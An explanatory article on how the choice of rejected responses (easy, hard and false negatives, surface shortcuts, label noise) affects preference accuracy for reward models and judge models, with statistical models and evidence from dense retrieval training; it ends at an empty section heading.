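# Hard negatives and inflated preference accuracy in AI alignment evaluation

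## What preference accuracy measures and how rejected responses are made

Preference accuracy is a standard measure of how well an AI system judges text. A tester collects prompts, pairs each with a better and a worse response, and counts how often the system ranks the better one higher. AI developers use the figure to choose the models that grade a chatbot's answers during training and testing, so it is often treated as a measure of progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The figure depends heavily on where the worse responses came from.

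Suppose a prompt asks what Schrödinger's cat illustrates. A good response explains that it illustrates quantum superposition, since the cat in the sealed box counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. Three bad responses could be paired with this one. The first is a friendly paragraph about feeding an indoor cat. The second, written by a small, old language model, mentions a box and some physics, repeats itself and stops mid-sentence. The third copies the good response but replaces "superposition" with "entanglement".

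A system can reject the feeding advice just by matching the topic, and the small model's answer just by detecting clumsy prose. Only the entanglement version requires any physics to reject, but preference accuracy counts all three rejections as equally correct. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a real grading model, which gave the superposition version 4.48, the wrong entanglement version 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

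### Preference pairs and scorers

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ (labelled better) and a rejected response $y_r$ (labelled worse). The labels come from human raters, another language model, or an automatic check such as running code. Comparisons are popular because they are easier to give than grades. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate.

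A scorer is whatever faces the test. Most often it is a reward model: a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, standing for the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

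The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The lead of 0.01 on the cat pair would give 50.25%. Training is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. It adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the training pairs.

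Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 4.48 means nothing by itself. The formula also makes an assumption about raters that real raters can violate. For example, no set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

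A judge model is a language model that a tester prompts to pick the better of two responses or to grade a single response. The prompt matters a lot, and *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treats each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. Many judges also give inconsistent verdicts when the order of the two responses is swapped, so careful testers try both orders.

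The remaining common scorer is a language model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy, meaning the language model that writes the responses, on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy $\pi$ still carries an implicit reward, which compares it with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from which training started:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

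Here $\beta$ is a constant that sets how far the policy may drift from the reference. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The chosen response therefore scores higher if training multiplied its probability, relative to the reference, by a larger factor than the rejected response's.

### The accuracy formula

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in a test set $D$ in which the scorer ranks the chosen response higher:

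$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, adopted this scoring rule for RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of reward models. Random guessing gets 50%. Guessing gets a lower score on some newer tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares one right response with three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%.

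The formula ignores the size of the lead, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by five points. The grading model in the cat example gets full credit for 4.48 against 4.47. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are tested, and the same scorer can get a different accuracy when the distribution of test responses changes. Pukdee and colleagues specify this distribution in their definition of accuracy.

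### What scorers do in use

People train reward models to use their rewards, not for accuracy itself. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, divides these uses by whether they change the policy's parameters. Two methods recur throughout the literature.

Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy alone. The policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the response with the highest score:

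$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x,y)$$

Malik and colleagues used N = 16 when they tested reward models this way.

In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO limits the size of each change, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The cycle then repeats with fresh answers from the updated policy.

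In both methods, the reward model compares responses that one policy wrote to the same prompt. A capable policy asked about Schrödinger's cat will hardly ever write about cat food, but it may well confuse superposition with entanglement in one answer out of sixteen. The reward model has to rank that answer below the ones that don't make the mistake.

### Six ways to make a rejected response

The simplest method is to take the rejected response from a weaker model. One set of pairs in RewardBench uses chosen responses from GPT-4 Turbo and rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. Developers also build training data this way. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, they took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, and used no judge to check individual pairs. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025),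 which proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are poor by its own standard.

Two models differ in their habits as well as their quality, though. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how far habit alone can carry a scorer. Suppose the stronger model uses some feature, say bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses, and the weaker model in a share $p_r$. If the two write independently, a rule that looks only for that feature and guesses when it cannot decide reaches

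$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

With shares of 80% and 20%, the rule gets 80% of pairs right without judgement of content. A surface feature that predicts the label this way is called a shortcut.

Real pairs contain plenty of them. Curci and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. In pairs from the Olmo 2 family length gave almost nothing away: the 7B model wrote the longer response than the 1B model in 48% of cases. Formatting can give the label away even with length excluded. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only marks such as bold type and hash signs separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so 50%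 is chance.)

Another method is to use a mismatched answer, which is a response written for a different prompt. The cat-food paragraph is a crude example, but the mismatch can be subtler. One prompt used by Malik and colleagues asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. Its rejected responses are competent essays on how the bombings affected international relations, the environment and American public opinion. Zeng and colleagues made the mismatch harder to detect in LLMBar, their benchmark for judge models. They had a weak model answer the real instruction and took the rejected response from a stronger writer's answer to a similar instruction, so the rejected response tends to be more polished.

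Testers can also insert an error into a good answer, as in the entanglement example. In a very small example from *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built on machine-checkable proofs, the correct proof that $a<b$ and $b<c$ imply $a<c$ applies a standard lemma to the two assumptions in order. The rejected proof swaps the assumptions, so it fails. For AI agents that use tools, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) lightly edits the best-scoring records of an agent's work, for instance so that the agent follows a constraint that no longer applies.

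Restyling changes the presentation of a wrong answer but keeps its error. Liu and colleagues wrote both right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. A tester can then pair a short right answer with a detailed wrong one. The only change to the entanglement answer that scored 4.66 was an added closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

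A rejected response can also be an unedited wrong answer from the same model that wrote the chosen one. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues drew several answers to each problem from GPT-4o, checked them against known solutions or unit tests, and kept one that passed and one that failed. Because GPT-4o wrote both, the scorer cannot use authorship to tell them apart. The mistakes are ones the model makes naturally, like the answers in RewardBench 2 that call a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° obtuse. Such mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones. When Malik and colleagues compared ways of building their set of factual questions, reward models did worst on rejected responses with only natural errors. The researchers suggest that reward models are good at detecting deliberately induced errors.

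In the last method, a tester generates many candidates and keeps those that fool a scorer. Zeng and colleagues showed each candidate pair to four ChatGPT-based judges in both orders and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. A wrong answer about the cat would survive this filter if it opened with a confident summary and the judges preferred it to the correct one. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) goes further by using the reward model's scores to steer generation toward responses that the model misjudges.

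### Easy, hard and false negatives

Rejected responses are also called negatives. An easy negative is one that a scorer can distinguish from the chosen response with little skill. A hard negative is truly worse than the chosen response, but a given scorer has trouble telling the two apart.

Whether a negative is hard depends on the scorer. A physicist spots the entanglement answer at once, but a reward model may barely separate it from the right one. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, judges built on ChatGPT did worse than chance, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT was used to select those pairs. GPT-4 got 73% of the same pairs right with a plain prompt and 83% with a better one. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a system for ordering products in online shops, uses products next to each other in an existing ranking as its hard pairs, because the current system can hardly separate them. Pukdee and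 colleagues define hardness without reference to a scorer, calling a negative hard when its true score is high. That works in an experiment where the researcher wrote the true scores, but is difficult to apply anywhere else.

Hardness also differs from the quality gap, the true difference in quality between the two responses. The entanglement pair has a large gap because one answer is right and the other wrong. Other pairs are hard because the two responses are almost equally good. In UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of preference pairs, about half the pairs differ by less than one point in their ratings, according to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026). Judge models still pick a winner when told to. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini graded two sets of responses only 0.19 points apart on average, on a ten-point scale. In repeated head-to-head comparisons, its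 verdict often flipped, including on questions where the two grades were nearly equal.

A false negative is a response labelled worse than the chosen one that is actually as good or better. Any method that labels by source will produce some. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels responses by model size and calls size a noisy proxy for the quality of individual responses. Careful benchmarks contain false negatives too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a RewardBench 2 prompt that asks for a *Game of Thrones* episode script. The chosen response refuses on copyright grounds, and the top rejected one sketches the episode. A scorer that ranks the sketch higher loses a point for what is probably the better judgement. Accuracy counts both this and a real failure on a hard negative as errors, so it cannot distinguish them.

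Responses are also either on-policy, meaning sampled from the policy being trained or evaluated, or off-policy, meaning from any other source. Like hardness, the label is relative. The wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote for RM-Bench are on-policy for a developer training GPT-4o and off-policy for everyone else.

Inflation is the part of preference accuracy that comes from easy negatives or shortcuts and would disappear on the comparisons a scorer has to make in use. Suppose four fifths of a test consists of cat-food pairs, on which a scorer gets 99%, and one fifth consists of entanglement pairs, on which it gets 55%. The reported accuracy is about 90%, but a developer who wants to pick the best of sixteen competent physics answers learns very little from it. Harder pairs can reduce the inflation, but they bring in more false negatives, and pairs chosen to fool one scorer may be of little use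 for evaluating another. The question is therefore which kinds of rejected response make the score informative, and whether the answer is the same for best-of-N sampling, for PPO and for training on the pairs directly.

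## What probability theory says about accuracy and the choice of negatives

Preference accuracy is an average over rejected responses. Given a prompt and a chosen response, a scorer has some probability $a(x,y_c,y_r)$ of ranking a particular rejected response lower. If a process $q$ supplies the rejected responses (a weak model, say, or an editor who inserts errors), the expected accuracy is

$$\text{Accuracy}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_r \sim q(\cdot \mid x,\,y_c)}\big[a(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

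A simple model of scoring errors, with hypothetical numbers, shows roughly how much the choice of $q$ can matter.

### Scores as quality plus noise

Let every response have a true quality, and let the scorer output that quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, so a better scorer has a smaller $s$. If the chosen response is better by a quality gap $D$, the difference between the two scores has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$, because two independent errors enter it. The scorer gets the pair right when that difference is positive, which has probability

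$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

With $s = 1$, a gap of 3 gives an accuracy of 98.3% and a gap of 0.5 gives 63.8%. A test with 80% wide-gap pairs and 20% narrow-gap pairs gives 91.4%. With the shares reversed, the same scorer gets 70.7%. A noisier scorer with $s = 1.5$ would get 85.6% on the easy mix, about 15 points more than the better scorer gets on the hard one. Accuracies from two tests are not comparable unless the tester knows how the rejected responses compare.

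Medical statisticians know this problem from the c-statistic, which they use to judge risk models. It is the share of pairs, each with one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had it. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the same $\Phi$ formula for the c-statistic and concluded that the same model should score higher in a more varied population. They checked the formula on 9,298 heart attack patients in Ontario. For a model that used only age to predict death within 30 days, the formula gave 0.760 and the actual figure was 0.759. In simulations, the formula became less accurate as the data became more skewed. Nobody has shown that reward models make normally distributed errors, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of an effect than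 for its exact size.

Varied cases can also make a bad model look better than it is. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a statistical test that compares c-statistics to detect differences between two patient populations. The test missed a difference when the predictors worked less well in one population, because that population was also more varied and the two effects cancelled. Similarly, a weak scorer on an easy benchmark can match the accuracy of a strong scorer on a hard one.

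### Which pairs tell two scorers apart

A developer choosing between scorers mostly needs the better one to have the higher accuracy, by a margin large enough to detect. The table compares the scorers with $s = 1$ and $s = 1.5$. The last column gives the number of pairs each scorer must judge for the expected difference in accuracy to be twice its standard error, assuming they judge separate samples.

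| Quality gap | Accuracy, $s=1$ | Accuracy, $s=1.5$ | Difference (points, before rounding) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 59.3% | 4.5 | about 930 |
| 1.5 | 85.6% | 76.0% | 9.5 | about 135 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | about 94 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.2 | about 1,700 |

The difference between the two scorers peaks at 9.7 points, when the gap is about 1.7. It is smaller at narrow gaps, where both are close to guessing, and at very wide gaps, where neither makes mistakes.

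The last column shows, however, that fewer pairs are needed to detect the difference in accuracy at a gap of 3 than at a gap of 1.5, even though the difference is smaller. Results near 100% vary little from sample to sample, so 17 errors in a thousand are easy to tell from 79. Easy pairs are therefore still useful for comparing scorers if the worse scorer sometimes gets them wrong, but the cat-food pairs are useless for this because no serious scorer gets them wrong.

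Test theory, the statistics of exams, has a name for how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones: item discrimination. The usual model gives a candidate of ability $\theta$ the probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

of answering question $j$, where $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ its discrimination (a separate quantity from the accuracy $a$ above). A high $a_j$ means that the chance of success climbs steeply around $\theta = b_j$. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that a question yields more information when its discrimination is higher, especially if its difficulty is close to the candidate's ability. Preference pairs need one adjustment, because a guesser already gets 50%. The useful range for a pair lies between 50% and 100%, which is why the informative gaps in the table have accuracies well above one half.

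Questions in AI benchmarks differ a lot in discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports roughly tenfold variation within each of eight safety benchmarks. A simpler measure is the correlation, across models, between success on one question and the score on the rest of the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports this correlation for questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It was 0.84 for one question but near zero or negative for others, where some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse.

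*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applied the method to preference pairs, using answers from 114 models. Its RM-Bench results are the closest real counterpart to the table above. RM-Bench has easy, normal and hard versions, in which response style favours the right answer, neither answer and the wrong answer, respectively. For mathematics, the fitted discrimination rose from 7.0 on easy pairs to 10.4 on normal pairs and 14.2 on hard pairs. For code, it rose from 6.6 to 8.8 to 15.0, the highest value the fit allowed. Chat (5.2, 9.9 and 8.3) and safety (4.9, 8.0 and 7.4) looked more like the noise model, with discrimination peaking on normal pairs.

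The audit also dropped 359 of the 1,050 easy safety pairs before fitting, mostly because every generative model had given the same answer, but only 150 of the 1,105 hard ones. Bad labels may explain part of the decline on hard chat pairs, since the audit flagged 32% of those pairs as probably mislabeled, compared with 13% of normal ones. The ability scale in this study also covers science and mathematics exams. The fit therefore shows which pairs separate generally strong models from weak ones, but a model can be a good judge without being strong in that sense.

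### The argument for wide gaps

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that evaluators pay too much attention to close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by the gap in true scores. A wrong verdict at a gap of 0.5 is weak evidence against a judge, and one at a gap of 3 is six times as strong, but accuracy counts each as one error.

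They simulated judges that all agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more a judge's errors fell on wide-gap pairs, the worse its overall ranking of the texts matched the true one.

They then tested six small language models as judges on 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays with human ratings. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and was consistent if it kept the same verdict. Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the widest-gap quarter of pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge recovered the human ranking. Consistency on the closest quarter correlated at only 0.25, which was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, an extreme case, kept its verdict after a swap in 22% of the reading-text pairs and 9% of the close ones. Its final ranking still correlated at 0.68 with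 the human one, about the same as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict in 78% of pairs.

This is a good argument against treating one agreement rate as a measure of a judge's quality, and it shows a limit of the noise model. In that model, a single number $s$ determines a scorer's accuracy at every gap, but a real judge can be good at fine distinctions and still get obvious ones wrong. The researchers' goal, however, was to rank texts whose quality ran from poor to excellent, whereas in best-of-N sampling many of the competing answers are close in quality. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and as the systems being compared become more alike.

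### Shortcuts

Now suppose the scorer has a weakness for some surface feature, such as length, and adds $b$ points to any response that has it. If exactly one response in the pair has the feature, accuracy becomes

$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D \pm b}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

with a plus sign when the chosen response has the feature and a minus sign when the rejected one does. Take $s = 1$, a gap of 0.5 and a shortcut worth 1 unit. Accuracy is 85.6% when the shortcut favours the chosen response and 36.2% when it favours the rejected one. Without the shortcut it would be 63.8%.

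The test result then depends on how often the feature accompanies the better response. If the better response has it in 82% of pairs, the share that Curci and colleagues found for length with Qwen3, the biased scorer gets 76.7%, 13 points more than an otherwise identical scorer without the bias. If the feature is equally common among better and worse responses, as it might be when one policy writes both, the biased scorer gets 60.9%, 3 points less than the other scorer, so the first test would have picked the wrong scorer for these pairs.

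A shortcut can also make a pair hard for the scorer when the two responses differ widely in quality. If the quality gap is 3 but the rejected response has a feature that adds 2.5 units to its score, the effective gap is 0.5 and the scorer's accuracy is 63.8%, the same as for two nearly equal responses. A careful person who ignores the feature would not find the pair hard. The short correct answer about Schrödinger's cat and the long wrong one are such a pair.

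### Wrong labels

Let a share $e$ of the labels be wrong, and let the wrong labels be unrelated to the scorer's own errors. The scorer agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a_{\text{measured}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect scorer has a measured accuracy of 90%, and a scorer with a true accuracy of 98.3% has a measured accuracy of 88.6%. A label error rate of $e$ multiplies every difference in accuracy between scorers by $1-2e$, which is 0.8 here, so the 9.5-point lead at a gap of 1.5 becomes 7.6 points.

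Wrong labels do the most damage on easy pairs, because scorers rarely make real errors there. With perfect labels, comparing the two scorers takes fewer pairs at a gap of 3 than at a gap of 1.5. With 5% of labels wrong, the order reverses, and the comparison takes about 217 pairs at a gap of 3 but 186 at a gap of 1.5. At a gap of 6, the same share of wrong labels raises the number of pairs needed from 1,700 to nearly 90,000. This is a practical reason to prefer pairs of medium difficulty, and the differences in accuracy alone do not show it.

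The people or models that label pairs also make more errors when the quality gap is narrow. A rater with the same noise as the better scorer ($s = 1$) would mislabel 1.7% of pairs at a gap of 3 and 36.2% at a gap of 0.5. These errors shrink the better scorer's 4.5-point lead at the narrow gap to 1.2 points. A benchmark builder who wants hard pairs is therefore better off disguising a large error than looking for two responses of almost equal quality, unless an automatic check, such as running code, can determine the correct label.

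The formula fails if the scorer and the labels share mistakes. A judge that overrates long answers will agree with labels from a rater who does the same, which raises its measured accuracy. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports one reward model that agreed with 78% of the labels the audit had flagged as probably wrong, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Overlap between its training data and the benchmarks is one possible explanation.

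### One chosen response against three rejected ones

Some benchmarks, such as RewardBench 2 with its one-against-three comparisons, are harder because of their format. If a scorer ranks the correct response above each wrong one with probability 90%, and the three outcomes are independent, it ranks the correct response first with probability $0.9^3$, or 72.9%. This is about 17 points lower than its accuracy on a single comparison, although the scorer and the difficulty of each comparison are the same.

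The outcomes aren't independent, though, because all three comparisons use the same score for the chosen response. If the scorer underrates that response, it may lose all three comparisons, but the benchmark counts only one failure. If the scorer assigns scores at random, the chosen response wins all three comparisons 25% of the time, not the $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ that independence would give.

Researchers who study perception solved this problem for people picking one of several images or sounds. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, give the standard formula, which for four options is

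$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^{3}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density and $d$ is the quality gap divided by $s$. The integral runs over every possible score $x$ for the right option, and $\Phi(x)^3$ is the probability that all three wrong options score below $x$. A pairwise accuracy of 90% corresponds to $d = 1.81$ and gives the right option a 78.2% chance of beating all three, about five points more than if the three comparisons were independent.

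Other features of real benchmarks also push the figure up. If the three wrong responses share an attractive flaw, such as too much confident detail, they tend to win or lose together. Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. A scorer that never fails on half the prompts and wins 80% of comparisons on the other half still has a pairwise accuracy of 90%, but it would get 75.6% against three rivals even if its errors on each prompt were independent. Its accuracy against three rivals could range from 70%, if it never loses to two rivals on the same prompt, to 90%, if it always loses to all three or none. The format alone would therefore produce a fall from 90% on pairs to the high seventies on a one-against-three test, so such a fall doesn't show that the rejected responses are any harder.

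### What reward models learn from their negatives

Rejected responses also shape the reward model itself, if developers train it on preference pairs. The theory of Pukdee and colleagues describes what it learns. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response comes independently from a distribution $p_-$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, Bradley–Terry training then recovers

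$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

plus a constant for each prompt. A response gets a high reward if it is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones.

Quality doesn't appear in this formula. When a strong model writes the chosen responses and a weak model the rejected ones, the ideal reward model estimates how much more likely the strong model was to write a given text. If the two models differ only in how often they use bullet points, 80% and 20% of the time as in the earlier example, a response with bullets gets a reward of $\log 4$, about 1.39, and one without gets $-1.39$. The reward model therefore assigns a 94% probability to the bulleted response being better than the one without. That is the correct probability that the strong model wrote the bulleted response, and the reward model would get a high accuracy on more pairs from the same two models.

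The formula applies only when the two responses are independent, and they are not when someone makes one by editing the other. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may then be unable to fit the preferences exactly. Training instead finds the closest fit, giving more weight to comparisons that occur often in the data. The researchers tested this with artificial preferences that no set of scores could reproduce. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for preferences that did fit the model. This is a concern for training on edited pairs, but less so for testing on them, where the scorer only has to rank the right response higher.

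Two properties of the data determine how quickly a reward model learns the right order. One is the margin, the difference in true scores between two responses. The other is what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity. Imagine two candidate reward models that disagree about the responses in the test. If they also disagree about the training comparisons, the training data can show which is wrong. If they agree on all of those comparisons, no amount of such data will help. Connectivity is the worst case over all such pairs of candidates: the smallest ratio of their disagreement in training to their disagreement in the test. With high probability, for any threshold $k > 0$,

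$$\text{Accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(\lvert \Delta^* \rvert \ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\,\lambda}$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the true margin between two test responses and $\lambda$ is the connectivity. The quantity $C$ shrinks with more training data and grows with the flexibility of the model. Wide margins leave room for estimation errors, and high connectivity keeps those errors small.

To see how hardness affects connectivity, the researchers simulated 16 items and used a small neural network to assign their true scores. They drew negatives with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha\, r^*(x,y))$, where $r^*$ is the true score. When $\alpha$ is zero, every item is equally likely to be drawn. A positive $\alpha$ favours high-scoring items, which are hard negatives, and a negative $\alpha$ favours low-scoring, easy ones.

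| Setting $\alpha$ | −16 | −4 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 0.033 | 0.957 | 3.97 | 3.28 | 0.489 | 0.006 |

Connectivity was highest for slightly easy negatives and fell sharply at both extremes, more so on the hard side. Extreme settings repeatedly draw the same few items, so the comparisons provide little information about the others. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high. In a related experiment, choosing negatives to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

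These results do not show that hard negatives are bad for training in general. The researchers held the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions fixed, so the chosen items change along with the rejected ones. A high $\alpha$ therefore confines all the training to the best items, while the test draws pairs evenly from all 16. A reward model that only has to rank good answers would face a different test, and harder negatives could well work best for it.

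Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which lean toward safety questions, gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP, which had the smallest margins but by far the highest connectivity, gave 78.4%. UltraFeedback's training pairs gave 82.2%, with lower connectivity than SHP but wider margins. Those pairs also had the advantage of matching the test data, so we can't tell from four datasets how much each factor contributed.

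## Evidence from retrieval and contrastive learning

Search engines draw negatives from millions of items, compared with 16 in the connectivity simulation, and their developers have measured how the choice of negatives affects both training and testing.

### Dense retrieval and the InfoNCE loss

A dense retrieval system searches by meaning instead of keywords. One neural network turns the question into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and another does the same for every passage in the collection. The system returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's, usually measured by dot product. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. A keyword search could easily miss the answer in a passage that calls Sauron a villain.

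For each training question, developers supply a positive (a passage that answers it) and one or more negatives (passages that don't). These correspond to the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair. The usual loss function is InfoNCE. Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), who surveyed the field in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, give it as

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(q,p^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{p \in S} \exp\big(\text{sim}(q,p)/\tau\big)}$$

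Here $q$ is the question, $p^+$ is the positive, and $S$ contains the positive and its negatives. The constant temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the positive. With one negative and $\tau = 1$, the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\text{sim}(q,p^+) - \text{sim}(q,p^-))$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models with similarity in place of reward.

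A negative affects training through its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that negative's similarity:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{sim}(q,p^-)} = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(q,p^-)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{p \in S} \exp\big(\text{sim}(q,p)/\tau\big)}$$

This is the probability that the model assigns to the negative, divided by $\tau$. With $\tau = 1$ and a positive with a similarity of 10, the gradient is about 0.00005 if the only negative is a random passage with a similarity of 0. If the negative instead has a similarity of 9, the gradient is 0.27, nearly 6,000 times as large. The model learns almost nothing from the random passage because it already scores it far below the positive.

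Random draws rarely turn up hard negatives. MS MARCO, a standard collection built from Bing searches, has 8.8 million passages. If 100 of them are hard negatives for each question, a random sample of 127 passages will include one for about one question in 700. In *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) looked for random negatives among the 100 wrong passages that a trained system scored highest, and found none. The training loss on random negatives was close to zero, and their gradients were orders of magnitude smaller than those of mined negatives, which the researchers had searched for deliberately.

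### From in-batch negatives to mined ones

Negatives drawn from the training batch itself require the least computation. If a batch holds 128 questions, each with its positive, the other 127 positives can serve as negatives for any one question with almost no extra computation. Karpukhin and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with 21 million Wikipedia passages to search. They also used BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, to find negatives that share many words with the question but do not contain the answer. The table shows how often the answer appeared among the first 5, 20 or 100 passages returned.

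| Negatives for each question | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random | 47.0% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| 7 from BM25 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 74.8% |
| 127 in-batch | 55.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% |
| 127 in-batch, plus one BM25 passage per question in the batch | 65.8% | 78.0% | 84.9% |

Adding the BM25 passages as hard negatives raised top-5 accuracy by 10 points but top-100 accuracy by less than 2. Hard negatives mainly helped the system order the passages near the top, so most of the gain would not have shown up in a lenient test such as top-100 accuracy. BM25 negatives alone did worse than random ones in top-100 accuracy, so the system still needed easy negatives to learn coarse distinctions.

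A dense retriever may easily reject a passage that a keyword search wrongly ranks highly, though. Xiong and colleagues found that only 15% of BM25 negatives overlapped with the wrong passages that their dense retriever ranked highest. Their method, ANCE, finds negatives with the retriever itself. While training continues, a recent copy of the model re-encodes the whole collection. For each positive, ANCE then randomly draws a negative from the 200 passages that this copy ranks highest for the question, excluding known positives. The researchers refreshed the encodings every 10,000 batches, so the negatives stayed hard as the model improved.

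They measured the effect with MRR@10, which averages one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the top ten. On MS MARCO, random negatives gave 0.261. The hardest negatives within each batch gave 0.256, presumably because the hardest of a few random passages is still easy. BM25 negatives gave 0.299, a mix of BM25 and random negatives 0.311, and ANCE 0.330. Later systems have scored higher.

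A very large number of easy negatives can partly make up for the lack of hard ones. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) shared passages across eight processors, which gave each question about 4,000 in-batch negatives. Without any mined negatives, their system scored 0.333, about the same as ANCE, although the two systems started from different language models.

### False negatives and filters

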